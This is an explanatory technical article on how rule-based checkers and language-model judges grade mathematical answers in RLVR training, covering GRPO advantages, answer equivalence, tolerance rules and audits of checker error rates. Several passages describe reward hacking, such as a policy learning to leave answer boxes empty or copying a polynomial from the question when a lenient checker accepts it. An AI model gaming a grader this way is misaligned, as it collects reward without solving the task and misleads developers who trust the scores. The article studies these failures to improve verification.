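# Language-model judges and rule-based checkers for grading mathematical answers

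## How a mathematical answer is graded and turned into a reward

Rule-based checkers and language-model judges are programs that decide whether a language model has answered a mathematical problem correctly. Each problem comes with a correct answer stored beforehand, called the reference answer, and the program checks whether the model's final answer matches it. A rule-based checker compares the two answers using hand-written rules for text, numbers and algebra. A language-model judge is itself a language model that reads the question and both answers and returns a verdict.

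Developers use automatic checkers to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes accepted attempts more likely. Human graders could not keep up with this many attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million verdicts across mathematics, code and logic. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term RLVR to an earlier training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

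### One problem through the loop

A model might be asked "What is the probability that two fair dice show an even sum?", with the reference answer 1/2. Researchers call the model in training the policy and each solution sampled from it a rollout. The policy writes out its reasoning and puts the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, so a rollout might end in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. An extraction program passes only the contents of the box, `\frac{1}{2}`, to the checker. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds a match with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the whole reward as a single yes-or-no test, `is_equivalent`, that compares the output with the reference answer.

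The reasoning is not graded, so a rollout that reaches 1/2 through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reaches it through a good argument. R1-Zero did receive a second reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags, but this reward depended only on layout.

Answer extraction can change the result. If the policy states its answer in a sentence but doesn't box it, a strict extractor returns no answer to the checker, and a correct solution scores 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the choice of extraction method alone changed scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

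The reference answer can also be wrong. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance looked for such errors by sampling several answers per problem from strong models. Where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, human experts checked the problem.

Developers also choose or rewrite problems to suit the checker. The answers to DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematical training questions are all numbers, expressions or equations, and the company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. ByteDance turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones to stop the policy from guessing, and altered some problems so that the answer became an integer. Integers are easy to check, so a checker's error rate depends a good deal on which developer's problems it grades.

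### From verdict to update

The algorithm that turns these rewards into learning is, in much of this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem GRPO samples a group of rollouts, sixteen in the case of R1-Zero, and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage measures how well a rollout did relative to the others on the same problem. Training raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when training reinforces a correct solution,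 it also reinforces any unnecessary paragraphs in it. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from an earlier copy of itself.

With rewards of only 0 and 1 the formula becomes very simple. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of the group, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an accepted rollout then has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of sixteen:

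| Rollouts accepted | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none rejected |

The first and last rows show why a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. Whether the policy solved the problem sixteen times or failed sixteen times, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm does not favor any rollout over another. ByteDance therefore discards such problems from each batch, as does DAPO, a GRPO variant.

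The middle rows matter for checker errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. (Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.) If one rollout is graded differently from all the others, it therefore gets a very large positive or negative advantage, and a checker's mistake can cause this when all the rollouts should have received the same grade. Suppose all sixteen rollouts on the dice problem are correct, but the checker rejects one because it says "50%". There should be no update, but that correct rollout gets an advantage of −3.87. If all sixteen were wrong and the checker accepted one by mistake, that wrong answer would get +3.87.

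### How the comparison works

A full rule-based checker compares the extracted answer with the reference in three steps, usually ordered from the least computation to the most, and accepts the answer as soon as one step succeeds.

1. String normalisation. The program strips spaces, dollar signs and sizing commands, rewrites variants such as `\dfrac` as `\frac`, and compares the two strings character by character. After this, `\dfrac{1}{2}` matches `\frac{1}{2}`.
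2. Numeric comparison. The program evaluates both sides as decimals and accepts if they differ by less than a set tolerance, so 0.5 and 18/36 both match 1/2. Some tolerance is necessary because of rounding, but it has a price: if the program allows an error of one part in ten thousand, 10,001 passes for 10,000.
3. Symbolic comparison. The program parses both sides into algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This is how $(x+1)^2$ matches $x^2+2x+1$.

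Implementations differ in which steps they include and how they carry them out. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones: Hugging Face's Math-Verify, the checker that accompanies the Qwen-Math models, and the one in the training library verl. In all three, a rule covers only the notation its programmer anticipated. For example, "50%" matches 1/2 only if somebody wrote a rule for percentages, and "one half" matches only if somebody wrote a rule for number words.

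In a single step, a model judge takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer and outputs a verdict, either directly or after some written reasoning. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses notation to show how this differs from an ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model computes $R(q, r)$, a score for response $r$ to question $q$, and must assess the response without a reference answer. A judge with a reference computes $R(q, gt, r)$, where $gt$ (for "ground truth") is the reference answer, and only has to decide whether two answers agree. That is usually much easier than solving the problem, and an answer written as "one half" should pose no difficulty. The drawback is that the verdict comes from a neural network whose input includes text that the policy wrote.

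### Two kinds of error

A checker can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The table below gives invented figures for two checkers grading the same 100 answers, 60 of which are correct.

| | Checker A (strict) | Checker B (lenient) |
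|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 52 | 57 |
| Correct answers rejected (false negatives) | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40 | 34 |
| Precision | 52/52 = 100% | 57/63 = 90% |
| Recall | 52/60 = 87% | 57/60 = 95% |
| Verdicts that are right | 92 | 91 |

The two make opposite kinds of error, even though they look interchangeable in the bottom row. Rule-based checkers tend to resemble A. Huang and colleagues measured precision above 99 per cent for all three they tested, with clearly lower recall.

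Precision also depends on the share of graded answers that are correct. Checker B accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones. On a harder set, where only 10 answers in 100 are correct, the same rates lead it to accept about 9.5 correct answers and 13.5 wrong ones, so its precision drops from 90 to 41 per cent. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the answers and on which problems.

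"Correct" in these definitions refers only to the final answer, but some researchers use a stricter standard. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team calls a right answer reached by wrong reasoning a false positive, and it removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from training because they are prone to such cases. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a choice about what the reward should measure. A checker that reads only the boxed answer cannot detect wrong reasoning, however accurately it compares answers.

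### Grading a benchmark and rewarding a policy

When a checker grades a benchmark, the answers already exist and no model is being trained on the verdicts, so the checker's errors stay the same size. In the table, checker A would report a score of 52 and checker B a score of 63, against a true score of 60. These errors matter to anyone comparing models, but a researcher can measure them by grading a sample by hand.

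In training, the checker's verdicts change the policy's next batch of answers. Suppose checker B's six false positives were all empty boxes. On a benchmark, they lower accuracy by six points. In training, suppose the policy cannot solve a problem, and fifteen rollouts give wrong answers while one leaves the box empty. If the checker accepts the empty box, that rollout receives the +3.87 from the earlier table, and the policy becomes a little more likely to leave the box empty next time, including on other problems. This is called reward hacking, because the policy raises its reward by exploiting the checker's errors instead of solving problems. Gupta and Joshi point to an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. Since the analysis holds for any binary reward, they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false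 positives.

A low error rate on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence about how a checker will behave as a reward. During training, the policy will produce answers outside that set, and it will produce more of whatever the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues found that some judges that classified answers more accurately after fine-tuning were also easier to hack in training.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

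DeepSeek chose a rule-based reward in January 2025 mainly because of this danger. *DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, had used GRPO with a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company stopped using neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. With rule-based rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are all integers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

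It is less clear how far that reason applies to judges that have a reference answer. The hacking described in DeepSeek's main text involved a reward model trained on preferences, which scores how helpful a response is without a reference answer. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. A judge that only decides whether two answers match should be harder to fool, though the paper does not test this. DeepSeek did use such a judge outside the reinforcement learning loop. It gave its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference and the response, and used the verdicts to select some of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of fine-tuning. A false positive there adds one bad example to the data, but the policy has no chance to repeat the same trick for reward.

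Other laboratories also used models to grade answers during training. In January 2025, the Kimi Team trained a reward model to decide whether free-form answers matched the reference. In April, ByteDance used a judge model to score answers to all its mathematical training problems.

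## When two mathematical answers count as the same

A study of checker errors needs a true verdict to compare the checker with, and so a definition of when two answers match. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, write it as a function of three pieces of text:

$$\psi(x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is equivalent to } y_{\text{ref}} \text{ given } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

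Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the policy's answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. In RLVR the value of $\psi$ is the reward. The formula does not define "equivalent", but its verdict depends on the question. Xu and colleagues treat the question as an optional input, and the three comparison steps of a rule-based checker use only the two answers.

Whether two answers count as the same often depends on the task. Both $(x+1)(x+2)$ and $x^2+3x+2$ are correct if the task is to find a polynomial with roots −1 and −2, but if the task is to factor $x^2+3x+2$, the second only repeats the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give a numerical example in *AutoVerifier*, where 1 + 3.14 is wrong for $1+\pi$ in an exact computation but can be acceptable in an applied problem where the solver should round $\pi$.

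### Four relations between answers

Arguments about checkers often mix up four relations:

- Identical text: the two strings agree character by character.
- Equal value: the two expressions denote the same number, function or set, as 12/36 and 1/3 do.
- Equal as an answer: the policy's answer meets the demands of this question as well as the reference does. This is the relation that $\psi$ should capture.
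- Correct in fact: the answer solves the problem, whether or not the reference does.

Software that grades students' exercises already distinguishes several senses in which two answers can be the same. STACK, a system that universities use for mathematics, has a test for identical expressions, described in its *CasEqual* documentation. The test rejects 0.5 when the teacher's answer is 1/2, but notes that the two are algebraically equivalent. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* gives the example of a student who is asked to expand $(x+1)^2$ and answers $x^2+x+x+1$. The answer has the right value and is in expanded form, but the student has not gathered like terms, so the mark depends on what the teacher wanted.

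It can be hard for a program to prove even that two expressions have the same value. For example, $\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10}-\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10}$, from Cardano's *Ars Magna*, equals 2, but STACK's developers report that their equivalence test cannot prove this. They suggest adding a numerical test in such cases.

Whether two answers count as the same depends on what the question asks for as well as on their values. The fraction 12/36 equals 1/3 but is wrong if the task is to simplify. Most graders would accept 85.71 for 600/7 if the question asks for a decimal, although the two values differ slightly. Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin make a similar distinction between mathematically correct and pedagogically correct answers in *A comparison of equality in computer algebra and correctness in mathematical pedagogy*.

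None of the four relations shows that the reasoning behind an answer is valid. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct and matches the reference answer, even though the method is invalid.

### Hard pairs

The pairs below are difficult for different reasons.

| Reference | Answer | Should it pass? | What a rule would need | What a judge must infer |
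|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_n^4$ | $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$ | Yes | The notation for combinations and its formula | That the question is about counting |
| $\pi/4$ | 45° | Yes | Conversion from degrees to radians | That the answer is an angle |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Usually | A table of units | Whether the question demands one unit |
| 1/3 | 12/36 | Not if the task is "simplify" | A test for lowest terms, and when to run it | Whether the form is part of the task |
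| $(x+1)(x+2)$ | $x^2+3x+2$ | Not if the task is "factor" | A test for factored form, and when to run it | Whether the form is part of the task |
| $(-\infty,-5)$ | $k<-5$ | Yes | A translation between the two notations | That $k$ is the unknown |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Depends on the precision wanted | The number of decimal places allowed | Whether the question wants an exact value |
| 2, −2 | 2 | Not if the task is to find all solutions | A comparison of complete sets | Whether one solution is enough |

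Huang and colleagues found the first two pairs among correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. $C_n^4$ answers a question about how many points the diagonals of a convex polygon with $n$ sides cross at inside the polygon, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Each crossing corresponds to exactly one choice of four corners, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$, and the fraction is the formula for that number. Without the question, $C_n^4$ could also mean the fourth power of a quantity called $C_n$.

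A rule that fixes one comparison can break another. Xu and colleagues count 18.8 as a match for 18.8°, and a programmer can get that result by deleting the degree sign. But the same rule turns 45° into 45, which doesn't equal $\pi/4$ (about 0.785), so the checker rejects a correct answer.

A checker also needs the question to grade an answer that omits its unit. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the answer is 6.79. Their rule accepts a number without a unit only if the question supplies the unit and the answer ends in a single number. Otherwise the rule returns no verdict and a model judge decides.

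Problems that ask for an expression to be simplified or factored can produce false positives. The symbolic step accepts $x^2+3x+2$ for $(x+1)(x+2)$ because the two are equal, so a policy could copy the polynomial out of the question and collect the reward without factoring anything. STACK tests form separately from value. STACK's *Answer Tests* lists tests for factored form, expanded form and lowest terms, and the *LowestTerms* test rejects 2/4. But a teacher who uses STACK chooses the test for each exercise by hand. A checker for thousands of training problems would have to select the test based on each problem's wording.

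Similarly, (2, 5) can mean an open interval or a point in the plane. Order matters in some answers, such as a pair of coordinates, but not in others, such as a list of roots.

When a problem has several solutions, a rule can expand any ± sign and check that the answer and the reference contain the same values. A judge can easily overlook a missing solution. But a rule can reject a complete answer because of its labels or order. In one example from Xu and colleagues' catalogue of wrongly rejected answers, the reference lists 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and then −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The rejected answer gives the same ten numbers, but puts the two runs in the opposite order and labels them "Sequence 1" and "Sequence 2".

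### How close is close enough

Questions often don't specify whether a rounded answer counts as correct. The usual rule is a relative tolerance, which accepts any answer within a fixed percentage of the reference value. Three of the four pairs below come from Xu and colleagues, who treat them as matches. The fourth is an off-by-one error.

| Reference | Answer | Relative difference | Plausible verdict |
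|---|---|---|---|
| 600/7 | 85.71 | 0.005% | Accept, if a decimal is allowed |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | Reject, if the answer is a count |
| 6.46 | 84/13 days | 0.024% | Accept |
| 1.27% | 1.3% | 2.4% | Disputable |

No single tolerance gives these verdicts, since any tolerance wide enough to accept 84/13 also accepts 10,001. The 84/13 pair comes from a question about how long two workers need together if one takes 12 days alone and the other takes 14. It is also odd because the policy's answer is exact and the reference is rounded.

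Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Such a rule doesn't define an equivalence relation, because it accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and 10,002 for 10,001 but rejects 10,002 for 10,000.

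A programmer could instead round the more precise number to as many places as the other one has. That accepts the three pairs from Xu and colleagues and rejects 10,001, but it also accepts "6 days" for 84/13. Whether 6 days is good enough depends on the precision the examiner had in mind, which many questions don't specify. Zhao and colleagues therefore make equivalence depend on a scoring criterion as well as on the question. The criterion is in effect a fourth input to $\psi$, and datasets rarely record it. They also note that earlier work on CompassVerifier, a trained verifier, treated ambiguous numerical thresholds as outside yes-or-no verification. An accuracy figure obtained that way is weak evidence of how a checker handles rounding.

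### When the reference answer is wrong

A perfect implementation of $\psi$ still gives the wrong reward if the reference is wrong, because it rejects the correct answer and accepts any answer that repeats the reference's mistake. Counts of false negatives and false positives usually miss these errors because they treat an answer as correct when it is equivalent to the reference.

The problem can be large in difficult datasets. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts re-examine the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. The revisions fixed faulty questions and explanations as well as faulty answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong references. On the items where the original question or answer was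 wrong, eight language models gained an average of 30 to 40 percentage points in accuracy after the corrections. Some of that gain may be circular, since Zhai and colleagues used language models' solutions to help find suspect items, although human experts made the final decisions.

These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary training problems, which are much easier to answer and check. Xu and colleagues labelled answers to questions from Big-Math, a large training collection, and mention only three questions with wrong references. But they were looking for checker errors, and their labels recorded only whether an answer agreed with the reference, so they would find a wrong reference only by chance.

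### How researchers establish the true verdict

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of answers by hand, so researchers mostly let a strong language model do it and check a sample. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to label 8,000 answers. Two people then independently judged 1,000 examples, 200 from each of four mathematical datasets and one general science dataset. The agreement between GPT-4o and the people, averaged over the two, came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, with a range of 0.91 to 0.96 across datasets. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

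$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each side gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. A kappa of 0.93 leaves about 35 disagreements in 1,000 answers if half of the answers are correct, and about 13 if nine in ten are correct.

The agreement is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The two people were classmates who worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o. If those instructions don't cover rounding, for example, the check cannot show which rounding convention is right. Huang and colleagues also don't report how often the two people agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o is as reliable as a second human. The overall figure combines easy and hard comparisons, whereas audits of rule-based checkers depend most on the answers that rules reject.

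Xu and colleagues took responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and gave them to two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high. They counted an answer as a false negative only if both models accepted it. A manual review of 200 such answers confirmed 199, and the remaining answer lacked a component of the solution. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

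The more serious limitation is that all 200 came from answers that both models had accepted, so the review measures the precision of the labels but not their recall. If either model rejected a correct answer, that answer was still counted as a true error and nobody reviewed it, which lowers the count of false negatives. The instructions may raise the count, because all four of their worked examples are answers that the models should accept.

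Xin avoids the need for human or model labels by altering reference answers in ways whose effect on meaning is already known. Adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac` cannot change an answer's meaning, so if a checker rejects the result, that is a false negative. Xin also changes the meaning on purpose, for example by adding 1 to an integer, to find false positives, where the checker accepts the altered answer. Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic.

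Xin achieves this certainty by leaving out the question being answered. The rewrites it certifies as equivalent include unreduced fractions such as 12/36, which it elsewhere calls "mathematical non-equivalences". Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the task is to simplify. Xin sets aside units, boxing and surrounding text as matters of each checker's stated scope, and concedes that this boundary is a judgement call. Policies also produce some rewrites more often than others, so the method can prove that a checker has a fault but cannot estimate how many correct answers the checker rejects in practice.

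Label quality matters more as checkers improve. Zhao and colleagues' finished checker averaged 93 per cent accuracy on four benchmarks. They reviewed 80 cases in which it disagreed with the benchmark's label, and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the checker. They were judging their own system and may have been generous to it. But if the 80 cases are typical, doubtful labels account for more than half of the seven points the checker lost, and a gap of one or two points between two good checkers is hard to interpret.

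## Correct answers that rule-based checkers reject

The answers that a rule-based checker accepts are nearly always correct, but it also rejects some correct answers. Published figures for this error range from 5 to 90 per cent of correct answers. Most of that range comes from differences between the checkers and between the answers they graded, and some from dividing by different totals.

### Recall on answers that models wrote

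Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, to 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's labels as the true verdicts. The checkers differ mainly in how they handle LaTeX. The verl checker mostly compares strings, so it matches two answers only if its clean-up rules make them identical. The Qwen-Math checker and Math-Verify parse LaTeX into expressions and can compare their meanings. The table gives the recall of each checker.

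| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average of the four | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on all four mathematical datasets and at least 0.98 on general science, so almost all of their errors were rejections of correct answers.

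The paper's introduction gives the average recall of rule-based checkers as 86 per cent, but this is the average for the verl checker alone, which therefore rejects about 14 per cent of correct answers. Math-Verify rejects about 7 per cent on the same data. Rejection rates vary even more between datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematical sets, even Math-Verify rejects about one correct answer in eight. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance questions, it rejects more than half. Huang and colleagues attribute this to answers that are more varied and less structured than those in mathematics.

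### Why recall falls as the answering model improves

Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from two R1-style reasoning models and was clearly higher on answers from weaker models. This gap can arise even if the checker treats each kind of answer the same way whichever model wrote it. Recall is an average over correct answers, and a stronger model solves more of the harder problems, where the answer is more often a long formula.

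The same checker can accept a smaller share of a stronger model's correct answers if more of those answers are formulas. Suppose it accepts 98 per cent of correct integers and 75 per cent of correct formulas. If a weak model solves 60 problems with integer answers and 5 with formula answers, the checker accepts about 63 of the 65, or 96 per cent. If a stronger model solves 68 and 25, the checker accepts about 85 of the 93, or 92 per cent.

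Huang and colleagues give this explanation, and it is plausible. It implies that recall on a fixed set of problems would stop falling once a model solved all of them, since there would be no harder ones left to add. But stronger models may also write the same answer in more varied forms, which would lower recall even on easy problems. Average recall cannot separate the two effects, but comparing recall only on problems that every model solved could.

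### A share of what?

Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions as well as identical text. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer, but two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5 per cent) were correct. The rejected responses came from 95,000 problems, and the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 40,000 of them.

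The audit's 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected responses, so the paper's abstract greatly overstates the result when it describes false negatives in over 38 per cent of model-generated responses. There were about a million responses, four to each of 250,000 problems, and the 87,000 false negatives were about 9 per cent of them. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted nearly all the others, its recall was about 0.90, close to what Huang and colleagues measured for their checkers.

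The same checker can have a recall of 86 per cent and a 38 per cent share of rejections. In an invented example of this, the checker grades 1,000 answers from each of two models and never accepts a wrong one.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 815 | 400 |
| Correct answers accepted | 701 | 344 |
| Correct answers rejected | 114 | 56 |
| Wrong answers, all rejected | 185 | 600 |
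| Recall | 701/815 = 86% | 344/400 = 86% |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 114/299 = 38% | 56/656 = 9% |

If $R$ is the recall and $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, then the share of rejections that are correct is

$$s = \frac{(1-R)\,a}{(1-R)\,a + (1-a)}$$

As a model gets more problems right, there are fewer wrong answers to reject, so the share of rejections that are mistaken, $s$, rises even if the checker stays equally accurate. A high $s$ may therefore mean that the checker is poor, that the model is good, or both.

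Huang and colleagues' data show the same effect. They tested model judges and a random-guessing baseline on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. The baseline's precision roughly equals the share of those answers that were correct, which was about 24 per cent on MATH and 18 per cent on Skywork-OR1. The share was higher on MATH even though Math-Verify has much higher recall there, probably because the model answering the problems gets few MATH problems wrong. These estimates are rough because they depend on the luck of the guesses.

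In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a rule-based checker on answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and counted 52 false negatives and no false positives. They calculated their rate of 10.4 per cent from yet another total, all 500 answers, including the wrong ones, so the rate among correct answers must be higher. If the model had solved 350 of the problems, for example, the checker would have rejected about 15 per cent of its correct answers.

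In their survey, Gupta and Joshi list the recall figures alongside the 38.5 per cent and the 10.4 per cent, but the three measures are not directly comparable. Recall is probably the easiest to interpret for training, because it is the chance that a correct rollout receives its reward.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

Xu and colleagues sorted the rejected correct answers into seven classes with 31 subclasses. The table gives one of their examples for each class. The last column is a judgement about what a checker would need in order to accept the answer safely.

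| Class | Reference | Rejected answer | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd | The question |
| Formatting | $(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,+\infty)$ | $(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,\infty)$ | A string rule |
| Notation | 2:1 | 2/1 | A rule for ratios |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{4}}$ | Numeric or symbolic comparison |
| Numerical form | $6\frac{1}{64}$ | 6.015625 | A parser that reads mixed numbers |
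| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Sorting, if order is irrelevant |
| Symbols | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | $a$, $b$ | The question |

Language differences were the most common cause of correct answers being rejected, followed by formatting and then notation. The ranking is approximate because a language model classified the causes, but it is based on answers that a model actually wrote. In one typical language case, the question asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that runs one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the answer is the single word "stopped", which is clearly equivalent to anyone who has read the question.

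The classes don't separate the cases that rules can handle from those that require reading the question. Some language cases are easy for a program, such as "1 and 3" for "1,3", or "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1" for "16,3,1,1". Some cases in the other classes are harder. The notation class includes 3,14 for 3.14, since many countries write the decimal point as a comma. A rule that turns commas into decimal points would accept this answer, but it would also accept 3.14 when the reference lists two solutions, 3 and 14. The symbols class includes $x^1, x^2$ for $x_1, x_2$, which is harmless if the superscripts are only labels but wrong if they are exponents.

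### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Xin's audit of rewritten reference answers collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks only for plain expressions such as "1/2". The others were a string normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath's code and a reference cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparisons.

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The table's last column covers all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites for every checker, using Xin's rejection rates for the kinds that the main score leaves out.

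| Checker | Rewrites in its scope | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

The main scores, which range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent, come from different sets of rewrites, although Xin describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. The string normaliser scores highest partly because its score omits sets and unreduced fractions, and it rejects every rewrite of both kinds. When all rewrites are counted, it does no better than the cascade. The overall spread is still very large, so the choice of checker and settings matters.

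The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites, so "we used Math-Verify" doesn't fully describe how an experiment graded its answers. That figure probably overstates how much results differ in practice, because well over a third of the disagreements come from two kinds of fraction rewrite outside the plain configuration's scope, and a developer with LaTeX answers has little reason to choose that configuration. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, part of an open-source framework for AI agents, switches on both kinds of extraction. According to a comment in that code, the reference answer must be the first argument, so a user could also get the argument order wrong.

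The cascade never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed, timed out or could not parse the input on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites. Unreduced fractions caused about half of these failures. CAMEL-AI's code returns a separate error status when it cannot parse an answer, so a developer can find such cases. But if the training program converts the error into a reward of 0, the policy still gets no reward for a correct answer.

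Xin found that spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the in-scope failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1 per cent of those of its plain configuration. Both configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or line break follows it. Hugging Face had earlier reported that an evaluation harness accepted only about 94 per cent of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin concludes that the problem is instead string hygiene, meaning the routine clean-up of text before comparison, and that most of it is easy to fix.

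The 93.0 per cent depends heavily on how many rewrites of each kind Xin included. Rewrites of spacing and punctuation made up half of the LaTeX configuration's tests, 15,704 of 31,266, and the configuration rejected 37.2 per cent of them. It also rejected 37.5 per cent of rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of those. If the test had included as many rewritten sets as rewrites of spacing and punctuation, the two kinds would have produced almost equal numbers of rejections. The mix would also be different in training, since a policy that puts its answer in a box may rarely put a full stop inside it.

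### Wrong answers inside the tolerance

Xin's cascade also made the clearest false positive in these audits. Its numeric step accepts an answer $y$ for a reference $y_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$|y - y_{\text{ref}}| \le 10^{-4}\,|y_{\text{ref}}|$$

The permitted error reaches 1 when the reference answer is 10,000, so the cascade accepts off-by-one answers for references of that size or larger. For a reference of 250,000, it accepts every whole number within 25 of the reference.

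The cascade accepted 206 of 1,287 answers that were off by one (16.0 per cent). These were the test cases with a reference answer of 10,000 or more, so the rate depends on the share of large answers in the dataset and is a poor guide to the risk on other data. It would be zero on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, and 100 per cent on counting problems with answers of 10,000 or more. Off-by-one errors are common in counting.

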